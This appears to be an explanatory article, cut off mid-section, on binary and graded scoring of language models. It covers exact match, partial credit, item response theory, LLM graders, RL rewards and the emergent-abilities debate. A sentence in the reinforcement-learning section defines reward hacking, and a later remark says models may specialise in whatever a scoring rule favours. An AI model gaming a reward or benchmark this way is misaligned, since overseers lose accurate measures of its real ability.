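# Binary and graded correctness scoring: what each measures and what each rewards in model training

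## What are binary and graded scores?

A benchmark measures how good a language model is, using a fixed set of questions and a rule for scoring the answers. A binary score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A graded score can also take values in between, so one wrong answer can earn more than another. School exams have long used both. A multiple-choice answer is marked right or wrong, while a worked proof might earn six marks out of ten.

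A score can serve as a metric, which only measures a model, or as a reward, which training changes the model to increase. The same formula can be used for either, but its faults have different consequences in each case.

### One sum, three wrong answers

The correct answer to 23,475 + 17,487 is 40,962. Suppose three models answer 40,952, 50,962 and 40,970. The table shows each answer's exact-match score (a binary score that is 1 only if the whole answer equals the reference answer), its share of digits in the right place, and its absolute error (its distance from 40,962).

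| Answer | Exact match | Digits correct | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,952 | 0 | 4/5 | 10 |
| 50,962 | 0 | 4/5 | 10,000 |
| 40,970 | 0 | 3/5 | 8 |

Exact match cannot rank the three answers. Counting correct digits ties 40,952 with 50,962 and puts 40,970 last. Absolute error puts 40,970 first, just ahead of 40,952, with 50,962 far behind. "Nearly right" therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses a measure, and the choice depends on what the answer is for. A shopkeeper estimating the week's takings would be content with 40,970, but if the number identifies a bank account, all three answers are useless. A teacher might look at the method instead, which neither graded column records. Forgetting to carry the 1 from the units column produces 40,952, while rounding both numbers to the nearest ten before adding produces 40,970.

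Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, use a similar sum to criticise scores that count edits to the text of an answer. The correct result of 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and the answer 2724 is one edit away from it but 7,000 off. They conclude that such a score reflects how similar the answer looks to the correct one more than how good the arithmetic is. The objection is fair, but absolute error can also give odd results. It ranks 40,970 as the best of the three answers above, even though two of its five digits are wrong.

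### The main kinds of score

Exact match is the simplest score to define. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026), a paper on language models that use tools, defines it as 1 if norm(answer) = norm(reference) and 0 otherwise, where norm removes unimportant differences such as the comma in 40,962. For two sets of trivia questions, the paper accepts a match with any of several listed names for the right answer. HLE-Diamond is a current benchmark of this type. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, it is a reworked edition of Humanity's Last Exam, with 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. The answers are free text, so Artificial Analysis uses a second language model to check whether each one equals the reference.

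Binary scoring requires a rule for what counts as equal, and that rule can itself use a graded score. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the grader computes a similarity between 0 and 1 and labels an answer correct if the similarity is at least 0.8. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form, in which the binary score is 1 whenever a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ. In the running example, a cut-off of "at least 0.8 of the digits" would pass 40,952 and 50,962 and fail 40,970, while a cut-off of "less than 9 units off" would pass only 40,970. A lenient binary score therefore depends on the choice of measure as much as a graded score does.

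The multiple-choice grade is the other common binary score. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) defines it as 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the options are 40,962 (correct), 40,952, 50,962 and 40,970, a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.28 and each of the others 0.24 scores 1, the same as a model that gives the correct option 0.99. MMMU Pro, a current test, has 1,730 questions with ten options each, so blind guessing scores about 10%. Artificial Analysis grades that test by extracting the chosen option from the model's written reply, without looking at probabilities.

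Partial credit is a graded score based on how many parts of an answer are right. The simplest formula is (parts right) / (all parts), which is how 40,952 gets 4/5. AutomationBench-AA uses partial credit to score models on office workflows across simulated business software. A model's score on a task is the percentage of objectives it completes, or 0 if it breaks one of the task's guardrails. *SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on scanning probe microscopy, has a similar rule for questions with several correct options. If the correct options are A, C and D, choosing A and C gets 2/3, but choosing A, B and C gets 0 because B is wrong.

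Partial credit need not be proportional to the number of correct answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, marked eight models by the official rules of Vietnam's 2025 school-leaving exam. In one part of the exam, three correct judgements out of four earn 0.50 points, where proportional credit would give 0.75. The models scored between 0.020 and 0.159 points less per question under the official rules than under proportional marking, and a model's accuracy did not predict how much it would lose.

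Distance-based scores fall as the answer moves away from the reference. The simplest formula is minus the absolute error, −|answer − reference|. In *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) used two others in experiments on addition and multiplication. One is relative error, |log(answer / reference)|. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.00024 for 40,952, 0.218 for 50,962 and 0.00020 for 40,970. They note that it gives most weight to the leading digits and the number's length.

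Their second measure, edit similarity, starts from the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string of digits into the other. They subtract this from the length of the longer string and divide by that length, so a perfect answer gets 1. For the three answers in the table, the result equals the share of correct digits. The two measures can differ when an answer is missing a digit. If a fourth model drops the final 2 and answers 4,096, one insertion repairs it, so its edit similarity is 4/5. But when the digits are lined up from the right, none of them match, so its share of correct digits is 0/5.

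*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced NUPA, a benchmark of number handling that reports three such scores. In one example, the reference is 31415.92653582 and the model answers 425.925535321. Exact match is 0. Digit match, which gives partial credit, is 8/13, or 0.62. The third score is a distance that adds the difference in length of the whole-number parts (two digits) to that of the decimal parts (one digit), giving 3. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) also reports all three on NUPA, with exact match as the primary metric and the others as auxiliaries.

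Scores on a model's probabilities require both its answer and the confidence it attached to that answer. The best known is the Brier score, (p − c)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is right and c is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A version for multiple-choice questions sums the squared errors over all the options, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives 0.75 as the score for random guessing among four options.

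Artificial Analysis builds the Brier score into what it calls the Decision Score, 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²), and uses it on HLE-MultiChoice, the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 99.5 points, and with 50% confidence 87.5. A wrong answer earns 9.5 points at 90% confidence and 37.5 at 50%. The grading here concerns confidence alone: a model that chose 40,952 and one that chose 50,962 would get the same score if they were equally sure. It is possible to grade both things at once. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) lets c take any value from 0 to 1 and reads p as the model's prediction of how correct its answer will be. (The Brier score can also serve as a training reward.)

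### Averages of binary scores

When a benchmark uses binary scoring, its percentage result is an average of zeros and ones. The result can look like a graded score because benchmark results nearly always appear as percentages. Terminal-Bench-Science, for instance, has 70 research tasks that a model carries out at the command line, and each attempt either passes or fails. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, so the figure it publishes is the mean of 210 zeros and ones.

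Binary and graded scoring differ in how they score each individual answer. For example, two models might each answer a hundred addition problems with five-digit answers. One gets 60 of them entirely right and every digit of the other 40 wrong. The other gets exactly three digits right in every answer. Both average 60% when graded by the share of digits correct, but under binary exact-match scoring the first gets 60% and the second gets 0%.

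Averaging binary scores over repeated attempts measures how reliably a model succeeds at a task, but not how close its failed attempts came to passing. For example, a model that passes two out of three attempts has an average of 0.67. An average of binary scores is also noisy when there are few questions. With 50 questions and a true success rate of one half, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and *Profile-Then-Reason* notes that differences below roughly 10 points may not be statistically significant with this many questions.

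### When every part has to be right

Exact match is much harsher on long answers than on short ones. If a model gets each part of an answer, such as a digit, right with probability p, independently of the other parts, the chance that it gets all L parts right is p^L.

At p = 0.9 this gives 59% for a five-digit answer and 35% for a ten-digit one, while the expected share of correct digits is 90% for both. The two scores also respond differently to improvement. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the expected share of correct digits rises by 20 points each time, while exact match on five digits goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same comparison using tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. For an answer of L tokens, accuracy is roughly p^L, while the expected edit distance is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

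The independence assumption is false, as they concede in a footnote. One slip can also spoil several columns. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues more generally that errors in a model's text are correlated, and cites a measurement in which only 9% of the tokens in natural text counted as key. Without independence, p determines only a range for the chance of a fully correct answer, from 1 − L(1 − p) to p. For five digits at p = 0.9, that range is 50% to 90%. If mistakes always occur together, the chance is at the upper end and length makes no difference. The p^L rule is best taken as a rough guide to the shape of the curve.

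### From metric to reward

Reinforcement learning uses a score as a reward. The model produces several complete answers to a question, called rollouts, with some randomness in word choice so that they differ. A checker scores each rollout, and the training program calculates its advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than its comparison group. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model produces new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that the model itself generates the training data during training.

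Suppose the four rollouts for the running example end in the answers 40,962, 40,952, 50,962 and 40,970, and the reward is exact match. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. The correct rollout is 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides these differences by the spread of the group's rewards (*Structure Over Scale*, 2026). GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage (*Learning from Own Solutions*, 2026). If a model reasons soundly for a page and then gets the last digit wrong, the update makes the whole page less likely.

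When the checker is an automatic test of correctness, the procedure is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker may compare a number with the reference or run a program against a set of tests. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the reward is 1 if and only if the checker accepts the final answer. But "verifiable" refers to where the score comes from, so an automatic checker can also give a graded score, such as the share of digits correct. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers think verifiable rewards are less prone than learned ones to reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at what it is meant to measure.

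The choice of measure matters more in training than it did in the table, because it changes the model and not just the reported results. Suppose the correct rollout is removed, leaving only the three wrong answers in the group. A digit-counting reward then makes 40,952 and 50,962 more likely and 40,970 less likely, while a reward based on absolute error makes 40,970 and 40,952 more likely and 50,962 less likely. Exact match gives all three the same reward, so none of them has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the group.

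A metric can still act somewhat like a reward without any reinforcement learning. Zhao notes that once a benchmark score becomes the target, both developers and models may specialise in whatever the scoring rule favours.

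## What does right-or-wrong marking lose about ability?

Exam researchers distinguish a test-taker's score from the ability behind it. The same pupil might get 80% on an easy arithmetic paper and 40% on a hard one with no change in ability. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that link this unobserved ability to the chance of each score on each question. These models let researchers calculate how much a score reveals about ability, and how much of that information is lost when every wrong answer gets 0.

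### Models for right and wrong answers

The simplest is the Rasch model, which dates from 1960. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, write it as

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

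The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter a for each question:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Discrimination (a) is how well a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a = 2, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly. With a close to 0, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well. The Rasch model is the special case in which all questions have the same discrimination, so the number of correct answers captures all the information the test provides about ability. In the two-parameter model, which questions a test-taker got right also matters, because questions with higher discrimination count for more. Extended versions add a minimum chance of a correct answer to account for lucky guesses and a maximum to account for careless slips.

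### Models for graded scores

Samejima's *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (1969) extended the theory to questions where an answer can be partly right. She sorted answers into ordered categories from 0 to m by how far the test-taker had got towards the solution. One of her stated aims was to compare how much information graded and right-or-wrong scoring give.

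Her graded response model has one discrimination parameter, a, per question and one threshold, b_k, per mark. In the notation of *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), a test-taker with ability θ has a σ(a(θ − b_k)) chance of scoring at least k. Subtracting the chance of scoring at least k + 1 gives the chance of scoring exactly k. For example, on a two-mark question with a = 1 and thresholds at −1 and 1, a test-taker with θ = 0 has a 73% chance of at least one mark and a 27% chance of both, so the chance of exactly one mark is 46%.

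Masters's partial credit model (1982) compares neighbouring marks instead. Among people of ability θ who score either k − 1 or k, the share who score k is σ(θ − b_k). The step parameter b_k is therefore the ability at which the two marks are equally likely. Masters kept Rasch's assumption that all questions discriminate equally, but Muraki's *A Generalized Partial Credit Model* (1992) gives each question its own discrimination parameter a.

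The thresholds in Samejima's model must rise from one mark to the next, but the steps in the other two models need not. Muraki works through a question with three possible scores, where the first step is harder than the second. The middle score is then not the most likely one at any ability. This could happen in a two-part problem where the first part needs the key insight and the second follows easily from it, because most people would get both parts or neither.

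The number of correct digits in the previous section's five-digit sum follows Masters's model exactly if a test-taker gets each digit right independently with probability p and θ is defined as log(p/(1 − p)). The steps are then at −1.61, −0.69, 0, 0.69 and 1.61.

### How much information a score carries

Fisher information measures how precisely a score can estimate ability. With N answers, the variance of a good estimate is roughly 1/(N × information), so doubling the information reduces the variance about as much as doubling the number of questions. For a binary score in the two-parameter model, the information about ability θ is a²P(1 − P). It peaks when P, the chance of success, is one half and shrinks towards zero for questions that a test-taker almost always passes or fails.

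We can use the same idea to measure what exact match loses on the five-digit sum. A binary score with success chance q gives (dq/dp)²/(q(1 − q)) of information about p, which is the squared rate at which q changes with p, divided by the score's variance. For a single digit, q = p, so the information is 1/(p(1 − p)). Information from independent digits adds up, so counting the correct digits gives 5/(p(1 − p)). Under exact match, q = p^5, which changes at the rate 5p^4, so the information is 25p^3/(1 − p^5).

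| Chance of getting each digit right | Information from counting digits | Information from exact match | Share kept by exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31.3 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 55.6 | 44.5 | 80% |

To estimate p equally well, a test scored by exact match needs more questions than one with graded scoring: 1.25 times as many at p = 0.9, about 6 times as many at 0.5 and about 156 times as many at 0.2. These ratios stay the same if ability is expressed as θ instead of p.

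The loss is greatest for weak test-takers because their wrong answers differ most from one another. For five-digit answers where each digit has probability p of being right, exact match keeps a share 5p^4(1 − p)/(1 − p^5) of the information, which is also the share of wrong answers with exactly one wrong digit. At p = 0.9, that share is four in five, so an answer that scores 0 probably has four digits right. At p = 0.2, an answer that scores 0 could have anywhere from zero to four correct digits, and a hundred answers would most likely all score 0. Exact match loses even more information when answers are longer. With ten digits, it keeps 59% at p = 0.9 and 1% at p = 0.5.

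*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) gives a general formula for the information about ability that is lost when detailed response states are merged into one score. Each state has a slope that sets how its likelihood changes with ability. The lost information is the variance of the slopes within each merged score, weighted by how often that score occurs, so merging states that have the same slope loses no information.

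How much information is lost also depends on where the pass mark lies. If the two-mark question above earns credit only for full marks, then under Samejima's model the binary score keeps 23% of the graded score's information at θ = −2, 68% at θ = 0 and 99% at θ = 2. If one mark were enough to pass, the figures would be reversed, and the score would do little to distinguish strong test-takers from one another. Exact match sets the pass mark at the top of the scale, so it measures weak models poorly.

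All the figures for the five-digit sum assume that the digits are independent. If a model instead gets either every digit right or every digit wrong, the count is always 0 or 5, and exact match loses no information. Treating the five digits as separate questions would then overstate the information fivefold. Samejima's and Masters's models avoid that mistake within a question, because they describe the chance of each total mark and assume nothing about how the parts combine. They do assume that answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, which could easily be false for several questions about the same passage.

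### When a higher score does not mean higher ability

Partial credit also assumes that answers the marking scheme scores higher come from more able test-takers. In the running example, counting correct digits gives four points to the pupil who forgot a carry and three to the pupil who rounded first. Only data on many pupils could show whether those who forget carries are better at arithmetic than those who round.

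Even a binary score can fall as ability rises. Lee and Jo model a right answer as the result of one of several hidden routes, such as a lucky guess, a shortcut or a full solution. They prove that the success rate can dip and recover as ability rises only if at least two routes lead to the right answer. For example, the weakest pupils might guess, middling pupils might be misled by a tempting wrong answer, and the strongest might recognise that it is wrong. Lee and Jo fitted their model to answers from PISA 2015, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, partly to study questions with this pattern.

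A faulty answer key has a more drastic effect. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected binary scores from 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions where stronger models were less likely to match the key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key, according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' verdicts. On such a question, a score of 1 is evidence against ability. Partial credit would not fix this, because the reference answer is wrong.

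One way to avoid the ordering problem is to estimate from the data what each wrong answer is worth. Bock's nominal response model (1972) gives every option in a multiple-choice question its own slope and baseline popularity, without assuming which wrong options are better. Muraki shows that the partial credit models are special cases of it, in which the slopes rise in equal steps. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted Bock's model to language models and fitted it to 189 of them, using 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. In one science question where the right answer is "the Sun", models with partial knowledge tend to choose "Saturn".

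Knowing which wrong option a model preferred increased the information per question by 101% on average, so a binary score kept about half of that information. The gain appeared on every benchmark. Fei and colleagues also estimated ability from wrong answers alone, and the resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from the full data.

But binary scores alone reached 0.979 on the same comparison. With tens of thousands of questions, even an inefficient score ranks models well, and the extra information helps most when the test is short. Fei and colleagues found that 41 well-chosen questions were enough for a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.85 with the full ranking.

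They also compared their ability estimates with Arena, a leaderboard based on human preferences between models' replies. For the 48 models that appeared in both, the correlation was 0.920, against 0.866 for plain accuracy. The estimates improved on plain accuracy only after Fei and colleagues corrected for how concentrated each model's probabilities are, which answer positions it favours and how it guesses on hard questions. Bock's original model, which uses the wrong options without these corrections, did worse than plain accuracy, with a correlation of 0.766 when it used the language models' probabilities and 0.831 when it used only their chosen options.

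### Answer probabilities as graded scores

A language model assigns a probability to each option, so it can give a graded response even when only one option is right, which human exams rarely allow. Truong and colleagues adapted the Rasch and two-parameter models to use these responses by replacing the 0 or 1 with the probability of the correct answer. In a simulation with 100 questions, they estimated the questions' difficulties from the responses of between 2 and 128 test-takers. With the Rasch model, probabilities from two test-takers were enough for a correlation above 0.999 with the true difficulties, while binary scores from at least 64 were needed to do about as well.

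The simulation favors probabilities, however, because Truong and colleagues generated them from the same formula that they then fitted, with very little noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). When they applied the method to real benchmark results from 6,612 checkpoints saved during model training, it failed to find a usable trend on three of ten benchmarks (BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). They attribute this to questions that were nearly all alike in difficulty and discrimination, so that each one added little information even when scored by probability.

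Many commercial models do not reveal their probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no simple probability for its final choice. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) therefore introduces a "fractional-response" model, which uses the two-parameter formula for the expected score whether the score is a probability such as 0.7 or a plain 0 or 1. The statistical argument for using probabilities is that a binary score with average μ has variance μ(1 − μ), the highest possible for any score between 0 and 1 with that average.

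Their simulations began with 100 models that had only binary scores. Adding 50 models with probabilities gave slightly more precise estimates of the questions' parameters than adding another 100 with binary scores. But adding a few binary-scored models to a group with probabilities made the estimates worse at first, because the method gave the noisier scores equal weight. The ability estimates for the original models changed little in either case.

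Takayama and Shimizu then combined two public leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. One leaderboard recorded probabilities and the other recorded right or wrong answers, and together they covered 6,544 models. Only 22 models appeared on both, and for those the binary scores tended to give higher ability estimates. Much of the gap closed when they turned the probabilities into binary scores by taking each model's top choice. A model that gives the correct option 0.4 and three others 0.2 each gets full marks on one leaderboard and 0.4 on the other. The two scores therefore have different averages, although the method assumes they are the same. The leaderboards also used different prompts, which may add to the problem.

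Researchers have also applied partial credit models to written answers. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used Muraki's model to measure political leaning, a trait with no right answers. They ran each of 105 prompts 105 times on each of six models, then used another language model to sort the replies into four grades of agreement or a separate category for refusals. They fitted a two-parameter model to the refusals and Muraki's model to the graded replies. Takayama and Shimizu warn that repeated answers from one model reduce noise without adding independent test-takers, so the estimates for individual prompts are probably less certain than 630 replies per prompt would suggest.

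### Reliability, validity and disagreement between graders

The calculations so far assume perfect marking. In practice, a grader has to decide whether an essay deserves three marks or four. Test researchers ask whether such marks are reliable, meaning that another grader or another set of tasks would give similar results, and whether they are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to.

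Studies of human exams support partial credit, with some reservations. Muraki tested his partial credit model on data from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school survey whose mathematics test mixed binary and graded questions. His model fitted the data better than Masters's, which suggests that graded questions differ in how sharply they separate pupils. But a better fit is not evidence of validity, and Muraki compared two partial credit models, not graded and binary marks.

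Finer marks also cannot make up for too few tasks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), drawing on a 1993 study by Shavelson and colleagues, notes that tests of practical performance need many tasks because people's results vary so much between tasks. Someone who writes an excellent letter may write a poor report, and marking the letter out of twenty instead of five would give no more information about the report.

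Language models now do much of this grading. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) tested three models, each with four prompts, on rating how socially appropriate language learners' responses were. The combined rating had a reliability of 0.93 if the three models are treated as a sample of capable models in general, and 0.98 if the result is applied only to those three. It correlated at 0.88 with the average human rating. This is good evidence that AI graders can give consistent partial credit, at least when several models' ratings are combined.

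Single judges are less dependable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) used Samejima's model to test seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge rated the same texts or images under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The model treats the prompt versions as exam questions and the quality of each text or image as ability. Reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty, and the usual minimum is 0.7.

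The least reliable criterion, whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, was binary and had reliability values from 0.34 to 0.53. The scale may not fully explain this, because the other binary criterion, whether the reply used the facts supplied, reached 0.70 to 0.73. Choi and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by scoring three criteria on scales of different lengths. Reliability was mostly between 0.70 and 0.87 with three points and rose to between 0.90 and 0.95 with five. Seven points brought no consistent further gain and sometimes lowered reliability. More detailed instructions made the judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt but barely changed their reliability.

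Judges could be highly reliable and still disagree with people. The image judges used an eleven-point scale and reached reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, the highest in the study, yet their scores barely correlated with human ratings. For text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. Choi and colleagues suspect that the image judges were assessing something other than what people mean by quality. If so, a finer scale would only measure that other thing more precisely.

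## Can the choice of metric make an ability seem to appear suddenly?

On some tasks, exact-match scores stay near zero as language models get larger, then rise steeply. This pattern worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly, without any sign of it in smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring and that the models were improving gradually.

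### From GPT-3's sums to emergent abilities

The best-known example is arithmetic. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In 2020 it published their results on ten kinds of arithmetic problem. Each test had 2,000 problems, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. These are the results for the five largest models when the prompt included worked examples:

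| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 29.2% |

The largest model also got 80% of three-digit additions right, about 25% of four-digit problems and 9–10% of five-digit ones. It often failed to carry a 1, the same error that produces 40,952 in the running example.

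Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays close to random guessing up to some model size, then rises well above chance.

Several of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. On its arithmetic task, accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. Other examples were multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, on which models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

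The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard such abilities were to predict. GPT-3 did not beat chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in architecture. Size was not the only factor, though, because on 14 BIG-Bench tasks a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had not, perhaps because of better training data.

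Wei and colleagues had already warned that scoring long answers by exact match could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. They thought this was at best part of the explanation, because many of their examples were classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

### How a smooth improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer and colleagues turned this suspicion into a mathematical model. It starts from the loss per token, which is −log p, where p is the probability that a language model gives to the correct next token. Researchers had found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law:

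loss per token = (N/c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. Solving for p gives

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. For an answer of L tokens, exact match is then roughly p^L, and the expected edit distance is roughly L(1 − p).

The table shows the result for a five-token answer. For illustration, it uses α = −0.5, so a model four times as large has half the loss.

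| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance each token is right (p) | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 3.8 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 43 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 1,200 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

Someone who saw only the exact-match column might conclude that the smallest model almost entirely lacked the ability, although it got half of its tokens right.

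However, the curve for exact match is no steeper than the curve for p if model size is on a logarithmic scale, as it usually is in these graphs. Under the power law, p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α), so multiplying by L has the same effect as increasing the constant c, and a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, with the same exponent for answers of any length. With α = −0.5, a model needs to be 25 times as large to have a 50% chance of getting five tokens all right as to have a 50% chance of getting one right. In this simple model, exact match mainly delays the rise, which looks sudden because the small models all score close to zero at sizes where the share of correct tokens is already climbing.

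Multiple-choice grading can also produce a jump. Suppose a question has two options, and the probability that a model gives to the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The grade goes from 0 to 1, while the squared error (1 − p)² only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. But a benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it rises gradually unless many of them cross 0.5 at about the same model size.

### Too few questions and too few models

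A small test can make a low success rate look like zero. A test with n questions has a resolution of 1/n, which is the smallest difference in success rate it can detect. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.3, it gets the whole answer right 0.24% of the time and has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. The test would need about 1,200 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, or about 9,400 if the probability per digit were 0.2. Scoring each digit separately avoids the problem, because the model would get about 150 of the 500 digits right on the same 100-question test.

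Some of the published examples came from very small tests. One BIG-Bench task that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions, so accuracy could change only in steps of about 3 percentage points.

Hu and colleagues improved the resolution without adding questions. They sampled answers to each question until a set number, usually one or two, were correct, then divided that number by the number of samples. With up to 100,000 samples per question, they found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size. One of their tasks, which asks for the title of a film, is on Wei and colleagues' list of abilities that emerged only with PaLM. A model with 2.4 billion parameters had a success rate of 0.26% on this task, which an ordinary test would probably have recorded as zero.

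With so many samples, some correct answers could be luck, so Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It". Their method does not work for multiple-choice tests, where random guessing gives a substantial score.

Small tests still produce apparent jumps. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) compares nine AI systems on 23 items, six of which are about crossing thresholds. Eight systems got none of the six exactly right, and the ninth got all of them. The paper attributes the jump to the metric, noting that every system scored higher when graded by the share of answer fields it got right. But that graded score can never be lower than exact match, so the comparison is weak evidence. The small number of items matters more, because a system with a 10% chance of success on each item would still get all six wrong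 about half the time.

Gaps between model sizes can also make a gradual rise look like a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. In the illustrative model above, a 26-fold increase in size from the first row would raise exact match from 3% to 51%, with no intermediate results to show whether the rise was gradual.

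### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 models. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply at the largest model size. When they scored the same answers by edit distance, the improvement was gradual, so the difference could only come from the scoring. Berti and colleagues dispute how smooth the rescored curves are, and four models are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

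A second test kept exact match and added more problems. All the models, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. Hu and colleagues had objected that replacing exact match with a smoother metric does not explain why exact match rises so suddenly. For these two tasks, p^L and the larger test together at least partly explain the sudden rise.

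For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They searched BIG-Bench using an existing "emergence score", which divides the total improvement by the typical change from one model size to the next:

emergence score = (highest − lowest) / √(median squared change between neighbouring sizes)

The result is negative if performance gets worse with model size. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. The emergent abilities on a list compiled by hand by Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, appeared under only four metrics. Exact match and the multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the abilities on the list.

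This is suggestive, but the 92% figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that the benchmark often scores the same task with several metrics, so jumps should have appeared under the others too. Their emergence score can also miss an obvious jump. Berti and colleagues give an example in which four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the score is the total rise of 85 divided by the median change of 10. That gives 8.5, which is below Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold.

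Chance could also explain some of the jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues count about 40 metrics per task and ten model families. Of the roughly 88,000 combinations of task, metric and model family, a few would probably show a jump even if nothing unusual had happened.

Schaeffer and colleagues could test this more directly on LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs. They picked tasks on which its multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is the best reply to Wei and colleagues' point about classification tasks, since these tasks don't involve long answers. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found jumps on MMLU in other models that remained under the Brier score.

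Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose, in vision models where nobody had reported any:

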